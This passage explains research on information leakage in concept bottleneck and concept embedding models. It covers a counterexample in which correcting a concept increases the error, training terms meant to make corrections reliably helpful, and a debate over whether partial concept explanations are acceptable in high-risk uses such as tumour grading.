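In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues proved that closely meeting the two conditions does not make corrections safe. Verghese's co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who also worked on Parisini and colleagues' study.

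Their counterexample has one known concept C and one missing factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is C + bU. The concept unit Ĉ is wrong with a small probability p, and the free unit holds Ĉ XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The head recovers U by comparing the two units.

Suppose b = 10 and an input has C = 1 and U = 1, so the correct answer is 11. If the concept unit is wrongly 0, the free unit is 1, and the head correctly infers that U = 1 and predicts 0 + 10 = 10. If a user then corrects the concept unit to 1, the free unit stays at 1, so the head infers that U = 0 and predicts 1 + 0 = 1. The correction increases the error from 1 to 10.

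With p = 0.01, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, yet localization holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. Increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large without affecting localization or the sufficiency shortfall.

This is more a problem for the definition than for the full-intervention loss, which would heavily penalise such an arrangement. Espinosa Zarlenga had also acknowledged that no property of the units alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the head.

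The added loss covers only the case where every concept is correct, so Verghese and colleagues tested it separately. They trained models with 32 free units on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting every concept raised the average task loss by 0.0198 in models trained without the added loss and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with it. Even with the added loss, 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the model did worse than with no correction.

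They propose another term that penalises each harmful step. During training, it compares the task loss before and after one more concept is corrected:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after − loss before)

Using both terms reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The full-intervention loss alone had made concept predictions somewhat worse, and the new term partly reversed this.

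The harm behind the 91.2% figure was small. An order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any intermediate point. The largest rise averaged 0.0054, equivalent to a drop of about half a percent in the typical probability given to the right species.

The benefit of full correction was even smaller, so these models hardly used the corrected concepts. The models in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment responded strongly to correction. One likely reason for the difference is that his labels were set by species, while Verghese and colleagues used annotations of individual photographs. A species-level label can give the head information about the species that isn't visible in the photograph, which makes corrections unusually helpful.

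Another remedy is to update the free units when a concept changes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrestricted residual as inscrutable and prone to leakage. Its model treats the concept and free units as jointly normally distributed, with covariances that the network estimates. If a concept's logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a free unit's logit, a correction that raises the concept's logit by 4 raises the free unit's expected logit by 0.5 × 4 = 2.

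In principle, this could prevent the error in the counterexample, where the free unit kept a value that made sense only with the wrong concept. Marcou and colleagues also train with the full-intervention loss. They report that their model is more accurate than competing models when the concept set is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective. However, people still can't tell what the free units mean.

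### Is a partial explanation good enough?

Critics also object that a leaking model's concepts don't fully explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the set of concepts is incomplete, it can't fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either. Since both explanations are partial, he sees no reason to choose the less accurate model.

The problem with this reply is that explaining the model's answer is different from explaining the right answer. If concepts are missing, the ones the model has can't fully explain the right answer, with or without leakage. But without leakage, they do determine the model's own answer, so anyone with the concept values and the head can recompute it.

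In the example of tumour grade and metastases, if the model doesn't leak, a doctor who knows about the metastases also knows that the model didn't account for them, and can adjust the treatment. If the model leaks, the doctor can't tell whether an adjustment is still needed. Parisini and colleagues add that correcting the grade in a leaking model could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

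They conclude that CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk applications, and warn that there is still no general way to interpret unknown concepts and include them safely. But they don't demand that every model be free of leakage. They found some leakage hard to avoid in soft CBMs and consider it acceptable for some uses, particularly if λ is high enough that the model relies mainly on its concepts.

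Free units have an advantage over leakage inside a concept unit because a developer can run the head without them and warn the user when the answer changes. The user still wouldn't know what the missing information was, but would know that the displayed concepts were not enough to produce the answer.

### Does the kind of leakage matter?

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They call a model interpretable to a person if both reach the same result from the same input, once the model's terms are translated into the person's. A model can meet this definition for some inputs and not others, so interpretability is a matter of degree. They argue that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when concepts are incomplete. They consider leakage between concepts always undesirable, because it disturbs the match between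 the model's concepts and the person's.

A later study, *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), gives some support to the concern about mixing concepts. It accepts that controlled leakage can help when concepts are missing, but in its tests on new combinations of concepts, CEMs took shortcuts across concepts, as a joint CBM did.

The two kinds of leakage are hard to tell apart in practice, because the distinction depends on which concepts someone has annotated. In the three-coordinate experiment, the units for x and y carried information about z. As long as z has no label, this counts as task leakage, which Barbiero and colleagues might tolerate. If a developer later adds z to the concept set, the same information becomes leakage between concepts.
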